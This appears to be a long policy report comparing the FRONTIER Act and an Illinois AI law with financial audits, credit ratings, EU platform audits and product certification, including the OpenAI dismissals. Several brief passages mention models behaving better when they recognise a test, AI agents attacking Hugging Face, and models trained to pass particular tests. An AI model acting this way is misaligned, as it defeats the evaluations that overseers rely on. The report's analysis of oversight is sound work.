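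The FRONTIER Act's IVO provisions follow this pattern in part. An IVO has to report when an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to tell the IVO each time it changes a model. The IVO would have to ask about changes, perhaps by requesting continuous access to the log of them. A developer also doesn't have to wait for an assessment before it releases a model. In Illinois, customers could rely on an annual audit that is eleven months old and describes a model the company has since replaced.

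Finally, a model may recognise that somebody is testing it and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Tests can still reveal dangerous abilities before criminals find them, and repeating the same test on successive models shows whether those abilities are growing. But an IVO that judged a model acceptable on test results alone would be claiming more than it knew. It would also need to consider whether anyone would notice if the model did something unexpected, how quickly the developer could shut off access, and how much damage the model could do first.

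### The OpenAI dismissals

A verifier often learns where to look from a company's employees. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk to a verifier.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on AI safety, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when the two safety nonprofits examined the company's records of the attack.

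The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. In September its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to that researcher. The company dismissed all three a week later.

The former employees gave their own accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and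 implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what they described in their public letter, and that it tolerates good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had violated its policies more than once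 and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It agreed with the letter's call to keep advanced models open to monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published details of the violations, the former employees say they received no written explanation, and METR declined to comment. Both sides may be partly right, because an employee can sincerely try to help an evaluator and still reveal something the company had good reason to protect. The designs of unreleased models are among the company's most valuable secrets, and the three had warned internally that some new designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Information about those designs could therefore be both a trade secret and important safety evidence.

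The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. According to the letter quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. An engineer who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may say as little as possible.

### Legal protection for talking to a verifier

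The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have given the three very little help. A developer must let a compliance auditor or an IVO interview its staff, and could face daily fines for refusing. But the bill does not ban punishing an employee for what she says in the interview. The government might argue that dismissing people who answer questions amounts to denying access. Even if a court agreed, the bill would give the employee no right to get her job back. The access rules also would not have covered METR's investigation, because METR was not a licensed IVO and was not carrying out an audit that the law required.

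Illinois offers more, though mainly to employees who go to the authorities. In the bill's engrossed text, an earlier version on the website of the Illinois General Assembly, section 20 bars a developer from retaliating against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers disclosures to:

- the state attorney general or the agency that administers the Act;
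- a federal authority;
- the employee's own superiors;
- a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Outside auditors are not on the list. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Most of what an auditor needs to hear wouldn't meet that test, such as an engineer's explanation that the test log omits runs that crashed, or that two teams use the word "release" differently. The section leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place, but that Act wouldn't obviously protect such a conversation either.

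Congress or Illinois could close this gap by protecting employees who truthfully answer a verifier's questions, provided they follow the agreed security rules. Companies could still discipline anyone who passed secrets to other people. Such a law might have helped Korbak if METR had been an official verifier and his contact with it was the real reason he was dismissed. It wouldn't have resolved the allegations about the other outside researcher or the executive's email.

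Twenty House Democrats have written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 31 October 2026). The letter has no legal force, so for now OpenAI's employees depend mostly on the company's own policies when they talk to outside evaluators.

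## Comparison with financial auditing

The AI laws borrow heavily from financial auditing. The signed report, the review of internal controls and the ban on results-based fees all come from it, as does the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois Act.

### How a company audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm examines them. Accounting standards govern how the company records its business, such as when it may count a sale as revenue. Auditing standards cover how the auditor should plan the work, how much evidence to gather and how to document it.

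Auditors rarely check every transaction. They look for errors that are material, meaning large or important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit. Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of $20 million, so the threshold is $1 million, and values its stock at $40 million. The auditor counts a random sample that should contain $4 million of furniture and finds $150,000 missing. That is well below the threshold, but if the rest of the warehouse is similar, the total shortfall is material:

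$150,000 × 40/4 = $1.5 million

Counting stock is one way financial auditors gather evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five methods from the international auditing standards: inspecting records, observing staff at work, questioning people, getting confirmation from third parties such as banks, and repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the same result.

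The auditor then gives one of four opinions:

- **Unqualified**, or "clean": the accounts are fair in all material respects.
- **Qualified**: the accounts are fair except for a specific problem, such as the missing furniture.
- **Adverse**: the errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading.
- **Disclaimer**: the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, generally won't accept a public company's accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion. If the auditor objects to the accounts, the company therefore has to correct them or persuade the auditor that they are right. An IVO under the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have much less leverage, because a developer could apparently refuse its recommendations.

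### From the 1933 securities laws to Enron

Congress made outside audits compulsory after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and led to a similar requirement for annual reports.

James and Chase Malackowski write in The Korea Times that Congress decided at that point who was qualified to examine companies. But for almost 70 years afterwards, states licensed accountants, and the profession wrote most of its own auditing standards and reviewed its own firms. Regular federal inspections began only after Enron collapsed.

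Enron, a Texas energy company, used a network of partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's account.

In November 2001 Enron cut its previously reported profits by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the following month. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron documents that autumn. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and the firm soon gave up auditing public companies. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty.

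Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the relationship between auditors and public companies:

- An auditor can't sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems.
- The lead partner, and the partner who reviews the audit, must leave the client's audit after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
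- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises, to inspect auditors. It left companies paying for their own audits and didn't require them to change audit firms.

### How often inspectors find deficient audits

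The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 public-company clients and at least every three years if they have fewer, and it publishes a report on each inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The most closely watched figure in these reports is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rates below are for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and the first two come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

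| Inspection year | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other firms did worse in 2025, with rates of 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO USA, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

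These rates don't show how many companies published false accounts. Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, and a PCAOB (2026) report on Deloitte says a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor never counted the furniture, even if all of it is there.

The sharp fall in 2025 has two possible explanations. EY, whose rate dropped from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. It notes that the SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and that continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB also published no study explaining the improvement. This evidence is circumstantial, and the post acknowledges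 that its account of a confidential process is speculative.

The same uncertainty could arise with AI. If IVOs began reporting fewer weaknesses, outsiders would need to know whether developers had improved or the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security had started licensing more lenient IVOs.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, so their work resembles an IVO's more than auditing past accounts does. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have usually paid for the ratings. In the years before 2008, banks that bundled thousands of home loans into securities could go to another agency if the first one was too strict.

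Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006, according to the commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis.

The way credit rating agencies earned their fees was only part of the problem. They also underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices because their models relied on a period when prices had mostly risen. An honest agency could have made the same mistake. An independent verification organization (IVO) estimating the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic would have even less history to work from, and it could make an honest mistake while also having a reason not to look for it.

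In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. This suggests that it is hard to take away clients' power to choose their evaluators once an industry depends on it, so Congress would find it easier to decide how developers get their IVOs before the first contracts are signed.

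### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The nearest precedent for an AI audit is Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they meet the Act's duties, such as handling complaints about illegal content and protecting children. Two of those duties resemble the FRONTIER Act's aims. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as harm to elections or public health, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them.

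The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes safeguards that go further in some respects than the American AI laws. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which the platforms published in late 2024. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and the specialist firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

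For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Zornetta found that Wikipedia passed all 77 duties that applied to it in the first round. Booking.com passed 33 of 80 and failed 17, and its auditor lacked enough evidence to judge the other 30.

In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Yet 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive and only 6% were negative, compared with 72% and 11% the year before. An overall verdict therefore revealed very little about how well a platform was doing. AI audit reports would be more useful if they gave a finding on each promise in a safety plan. (KPMG is itself one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how well the system appears to work.)

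Researchers have been much more critical. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the legal text verbatim as its standard and added Facebook's own definition where the law was vague. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Publishing such definitions is useful, but an auditor who accepts them without question lets the client set the standard it is audited against.

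Auditors also did little testing of their own. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, although video recommendations are an obvious source of risk. Solarova and colleagues argue that financial auditing methods suit systems that stay the same until someone changes them, while a recommendation system responds differently to each user. They propose creating simulated users and recording what the system shows them. Auditors can't safely rely on a platform's own explanations. In one study they cite, TikTok told accounts that it was showing them certain videos because they had "commented on similar videos", even though those accounts had never commented on anything.

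On systemic risk, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, without judging whether it had found the right ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO with no settled standard for adequacy could likewise check only that a process was documented, although it would have to give the government its proposed tests and methods before it received a licence.

Auditors also withheld opinions where they were most needed. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that they should often give no opinion on a duty if the European Commission was investigating the platform's compliance with it. Its reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 expressly allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Act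 does let an auditor who is "unable" to reach an opinion explain why, so the dispute is about whether an investigation makes an auditor unable to reach one. Holznagel has the better argument, because an auditor can report what its own evidence shows and acknowledge that the Commission may know more. FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation.

FTI was also the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

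Albert treats the switch as a sign that platforms may be able to replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's motive isn't certain, and AliExpress changed auditors too. But the law allowed X to dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding, as the hypothetical Marlow Systems did with its IVO. FTI wasn't always strict. It found that X gave outside researchers the data access the law requires, while the Commission's preliminary charges alleged that X did not.

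These audits will soon apply to an AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. If publication takes as long as it did in the first round, ChatGPT's first audit report will appear in spring 2028. The audit will cover risks such as harm to minors and elections, but it will include no specific test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

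### Where the AI schemes differ

| | Audit of a U.S. public company | AI compliance audit (Illinois and FRONTIER Act) | IVO assessment (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier judges | The past year's accounts | Whether the developer followed its safety plan; in Illinois, also the plan's contents | Whether the plan and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough |
| Standard | Detailed accounting rules | Mostly the developer's own promises | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
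| Who hires the verifier | Independent directors | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs |
| Must the client disclose disagreements when it changes verifier? | Yes | No | No |
| Who checks the verifier's work | PCAOB inspectors | Nobody routinely | Under Secretary, who can order repeat assessments |
| Can people harmed sue the verifier? | Investors often can | No special immunity | Almost never |

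The compliance audit is fairly similar to a financial audit. In both, the auditor compares records of past events with a written standard, and can test a sample of model releases much as it would test a sample of sales. The main difference is that a developer writes most of the safety plan it is audited against, while a company can't write its own accounting rules.

The IVO's task is less like a financial audit, because it has to judge harm that hasn't happened. Financial auditors also make some judgments about the future, such as when they assess a bank's estimate of how many loans will go bad or consider whether a company is likely to survive the next year. This is among the harder parts of the job. Ho and Flook report that testing estimates was one of the most common sources of deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton. But a bank has records of thousands of earlier loans, and within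 a few years it will know how many borrowers paid. If an IVO put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the true chance was 1 in 100, decades could still pass without one.

Some protections would transfer easily. When a public company changes auditors, it must promptly tell the SEC and disclose any serious disagreements with the former auditor from the previous two years. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with that account. A similar rule for IVOs would have revealed why Marlow dismissed its IVO, at almost no cost. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw accreditation. It could also inspect the compliance auditors that nobody checks now, though doubts about the PCAOB's latest results show that the new body would need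 protection from political pressure.

Having independent directors hire the IVO would help less than it does in financial auditing. Directors represent shareholders, who benefit from a strict auditor because they lose money when accounts are false. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be shareholders, so directors might reasonably think a cheaper, more lenient IVO would serve shareholders better.

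### Whether an auditor must be able to build the model

One objection to all these schemes is that only people who can build a frontier model can audit one. If this were true, nearly every qualified auditor would work for a developer or have recently left one.

Financial auditing gives little support to the claim that auditors need the same expertise as the companies they audit. An accountant who can't drill a well can still audit an oil company with help from a geologist who estimates the reserves. Andersen's failure at Enron wasn't simply due to a lack of expertise, since one of its own specialists had raised objections.

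Much of an AI audit is similar to a financial audit. An auditor wouldn't need to know how to train a model to discover that Marlow Systems had counted refusals as wrong answers. Judging whether the questions covered the dangerous steps in an experiment would take a biologist, and many engineers who build models couldn't do it. Checking who could copy the model's weights would take a security specialist.

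In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers. But they argue that evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, together with cybersecurity and accounting firms, already have much of what verification needs. Freedman and Hadfield both favour the FRONTIER Act, and Freedman runs Fathom, so they have reason to be optimistic about the supply of outside expertise. They are right that it exists, even if the supply is small.

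The claim is strongest for questions about how a model works internally. An auditor may need experience training large models to recognise that a new design will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, or that engineers have trained it to do well on a particular test. Without that experience, an audit team might give no opinion, as EY did with YouTube's algorithms, although EY may have been worried about liability rather than short of skill.

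A team therefore needs some members who have built advanced models, but not every member needs this experience. Former developer staff are the obvious recruits, if they meet the conditions of independence. The team wouldn't need the thousands of chips and hundreds of engineers it takes to produce a frontier model.

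## Comparison with product certification

Product certifiers examine a company's product, usually before anyone can buy it, whereas financial auditors examine the company's statements about itself. Many people probably imagine product certification when they hear that an AI model has been independently verified.

### How a mark comes to matter

Suppose a company wants to sell a new electric kettle. A written standard limits how hot the handle may get and specifies what has to happen if the kettle boils dry. The company sends a few kettles to a laboratory, which tests them against the standard. If they pass, the company may put the laboratory's mark on every kettle that matches them. Inspectors then visit the factory to check that the kettles being made still match the tested ones. If they don't, the laboratory can withdraw the mark.

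Underwriters Laboratories (UL) did much to establish this system in the United States. Its authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), begins with the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They sent for a young electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, and insured it partly because of his inspections. In 1894, with backing from insurers and some manufacturers, Merrill opened a testing laboratory in a hayloft above a fire patrol station.

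By 1916 a test took a month on average. About half the products passed, and the manufacturer paid either way. Councils of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, had to approve the findings.

In a 1914 speech reproduced in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), Merrill called testing a sample "of itself, insufficient". By then UL did 60% of its work outside its laboratories. Its inspectors checked production at about 1,000 factories, and in some industries they also collected and retested products that customers had been using for months or years.

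The mark mattered because others acted on it. UL sent favourable results to insurance organisations, so an insurer deciding whether to cover a warehouse could ask whether its fire doors had labels. The National Fire Protection Association built UL's findings into its codes. A manufacturer could sell unlabelled goods but would have found fewer buyers. UL issued a few thousand labels when the service began and about 40 million in 1913. Its marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year, according to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*.

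UL separated its finances from the insurers' national board in 1917 and concentrated on testing products for manufacturers, who paid its fees. It therefore depended on the companies it judged, as an IVO would. But the insurers who read its reports stood to lose money if a labelled product started a fire, so they had good reason to notice if the labels became unreliable.

An IVO's reports on catastrophic risk would have no readers comparable to the buyers who rely on product certification. A hospital might refuse to buy an uncertified booking assistant because patients could sue the hospital. A customer of the hypothetical Marlow Systems has much less reason to ask whether Marlow's model could help somebody else start an epidemic, since the customer wouldn't pay for the damage.

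UL's history also shows that a mark covers only the properties tested. Its first official test report, in March 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof, although it failed as an electrical insulator. UL and other fire-safety experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, but it also killed people who inhaled its fibres, a danger that a fire test couldn't have revealed.

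### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

The European Union requires outside certification for many risky products, including medical implants. National governments designate private firms, called notified bodies, to carry it out. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of these firms, and can't legally sell a high-risk implant without the firm's certificate.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. But from October 2002 PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and health authorities advised women to have the implants removed. One of the resulting lawsuits against TÜV had more than 8,500 parties.

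The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes how TÜV missed the fraud. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected.

The purchasing records would have exposed PIP. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

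TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP systematically hid the other gel and that a notified body's job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. Criminal courts found that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud. TÜV also argued in the French case that matching gel purchases to production meant sorting through orders for many different materials, and that an auditor would have no reason to do this without some sign of trouble.

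The Court of Justice of the European Union partly agreed, ruling in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or check business records. But they had a "duty to be alert", and had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might break the rules. *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court's summary for the press, adds that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the products. The court left the conditions under which those people could claim compensation to national law.

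DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) then rejected a €40,000 claim from the woman whose case had gone to the EU court. Three years later, in another case, the same court's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) held that the law did not rule out a patient's claim against a notified body for negligence. MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) says the court found notified bodies liable outside contract. This overstates the ruling, because the patient still had to prove that TÜV had failed in its duties.

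French courts went further, and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It said TÜV should have carried out surprise inspections because of the mismatch between gel and implants, and that these would have exposed the fraud. In a later case, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

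In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit. The evidence was in the purchasing department's accounts, which TÜV's auditors had acknowledged checking. But the court overturned part of the 2021 ruling, which had blamed TÜV for certificates going back to April 2001. The fraud didn't begin until late 2002, and the appeal court itself had said that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon.

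An AI compliance auditor could easily make TÜV's argument. Suppose Marlow's electricity bills show that 20,000 chips ran at full power for three months, but none of the models it lists is large enough to explain this. An auditor who only checks whether staff followed the safety plan for the listed models might never compare the bills with the list. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no explicit duty to be alert, although an IVO's lead partner would have to certify that the IVO's report omits nothing material. The text gives an IVO timely access "upon request", which allows continuing monitoring but probably not an unannounced visit.

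The EU has since changed its rules. Its Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance, while the FRONTIER Act would make IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The PIP cases dragged on for years and produced contradictory rulings, which suggests that lawsuits are a poor way to compensate victims quickly. But witness statements and purchasing accounts in those cases revealed how the certifier had worked.

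### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

Freedman and Hadfield argue in Fortune that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing an aircraft, it wouldn't decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. By law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new design, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 staff.

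Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing in 2016, the company extended the software to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far.

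An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the authorised employees knew about this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

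Unlike the inquiries that blamed delegation, a committee that advised the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a sound part of it. The FAA could hardly have employed another 1,500 specialists, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each authorised employee individually, and managers who interfere with these employees face fines. The agency must also review the assumptions about pilots' reactions underlying a critical design feature before it delegates checks of that feature.

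The FRONTIER Act wouldn't let Marlow's staff act as its IVO, because an IVO has to be independent of the AI industry. Other problems from the FAA's certification of MCAS could still recur. The Department of Commerce could come to rely on IVOs without having enough experts to check them. A verifier could also assess an early version of a model's safeguards and never learn that engineers had changed them, much as the FAA lost track of changes to MCAS.

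### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to assess some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. If software that reads medical scans must already be assessed by a notified body under medical device rules, that body also checks the Act's requirements. A system that identifies people by their faces must also be assessed by a notified body, unless its developer has followed recognised European standards.

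For most other high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own system. Article 43 of the Act allows this for systems for underwriting loans or deciding who qualifies for social benefits, although Fortune (2026) reported in January that these systems must undergo an external assessment.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

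The largest general-purpose models don't need a certificate from a notified body. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises this. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. TNW reports that a third of the members of the EU's scientific panel can together ask the Commission to demand a developer's documents.

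The provisions on external evaluation are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models and to give outside evaluators free access. They may skip the external test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception may be important because so few evaluators are available.

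The 2026 delay applies to high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### Why a model is harder to certify than a kettle

A certified kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory, and its purpose is well known. Marlow, by contrast, can update its model at any time, and within hours customers may be using it for tasks as varied as writing contracts, planning chemistry experiments and controlling other software.

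A model is easier to certify than an implant in one respect. Every copy of a given version is identical, and an inspector can confirm this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. A similar check would have prevented PIP from switching gels. But the fingerprint covers only the weights, so Marlow could still change the model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to the internet or weakening the filter that blocks dangerous answers.

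The EU's rules for high-risk systems require a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the developer planned for and the first assessment covered. The FRONTIER Act also uses the term "substantial modification". In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, examples include adding a new feature, letting customers fine-tune a model, and releasing its weights. Such a change would require the developer to publish a new report on the model, including the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't automatically trigger a new assessment by the IVO.

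| | UL label | EU notified body (implants) | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier examines | A sample, then factory output | The design and the maker's quality system | The developer's safety plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
| Standard | Published technical standards | EU law and technical standards | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| After a change to the product | Output that no longer matches the sample gets no label | Major changes need fresh approval | The IVO reports if its earlier favourable finding no longer holds |
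| After a bad result | No label, so insurers and buyers may refuse the product | The maker can't legally sell the product | The developer can carry on unless the government issues an emergency order |

The IVO has no single product to pass or fail and no mark to withdraw. By the early 1920s a single volume of UL's standards ran to more than 500 pages, but the standards weren't statutes, so UL could revise them without asking Congress. The worry that fixed rules go out of date, which Fathom repeated when it welcomed the bill, therefore applies less to them. Published standards also let buyers compare products. If every IVO used its own tests, favourable reports on Marlow and a competitor from different IVOs wouldn't show which company was safer.

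Certification would suit narrower claims better. A laboratory could certify that Marlow's booking assistant recognises urgent messages, or that nobody can copy the model's weights without two people's approval, because failure can be defined in advance.

### The crash-test analogy

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield, who worked on the IVO model with Fathom, described verification as "an independent crash test of the products themselves" and contrasted it with an audit of whether a laboratory had kept its promises. In a crash test, the carmaker doesn't choose the speed or score the result, and buyers can compare cars that have all taken the same test.

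The comparison with product certification doesn't describe the legislation very well. Both the June draft, which Hadfield was writing about, and the July bill have an IVO judge a company's safety plan. The IVO would surely test models as part of that, but much of its work would be closer to inspecting a carmaker's engineering department than to testing its cars.

Another difficulty is that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and computing budget around it, as OpenAI emphasised in its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations. Fathom compares testing the model alone to "crash-testing the engine, not the car". But a car has one engine in one body, while customers build thousands of products around the same model, many of them after the test. A verifier can test the complete booking assistant, but not every product that somebody might build next year.

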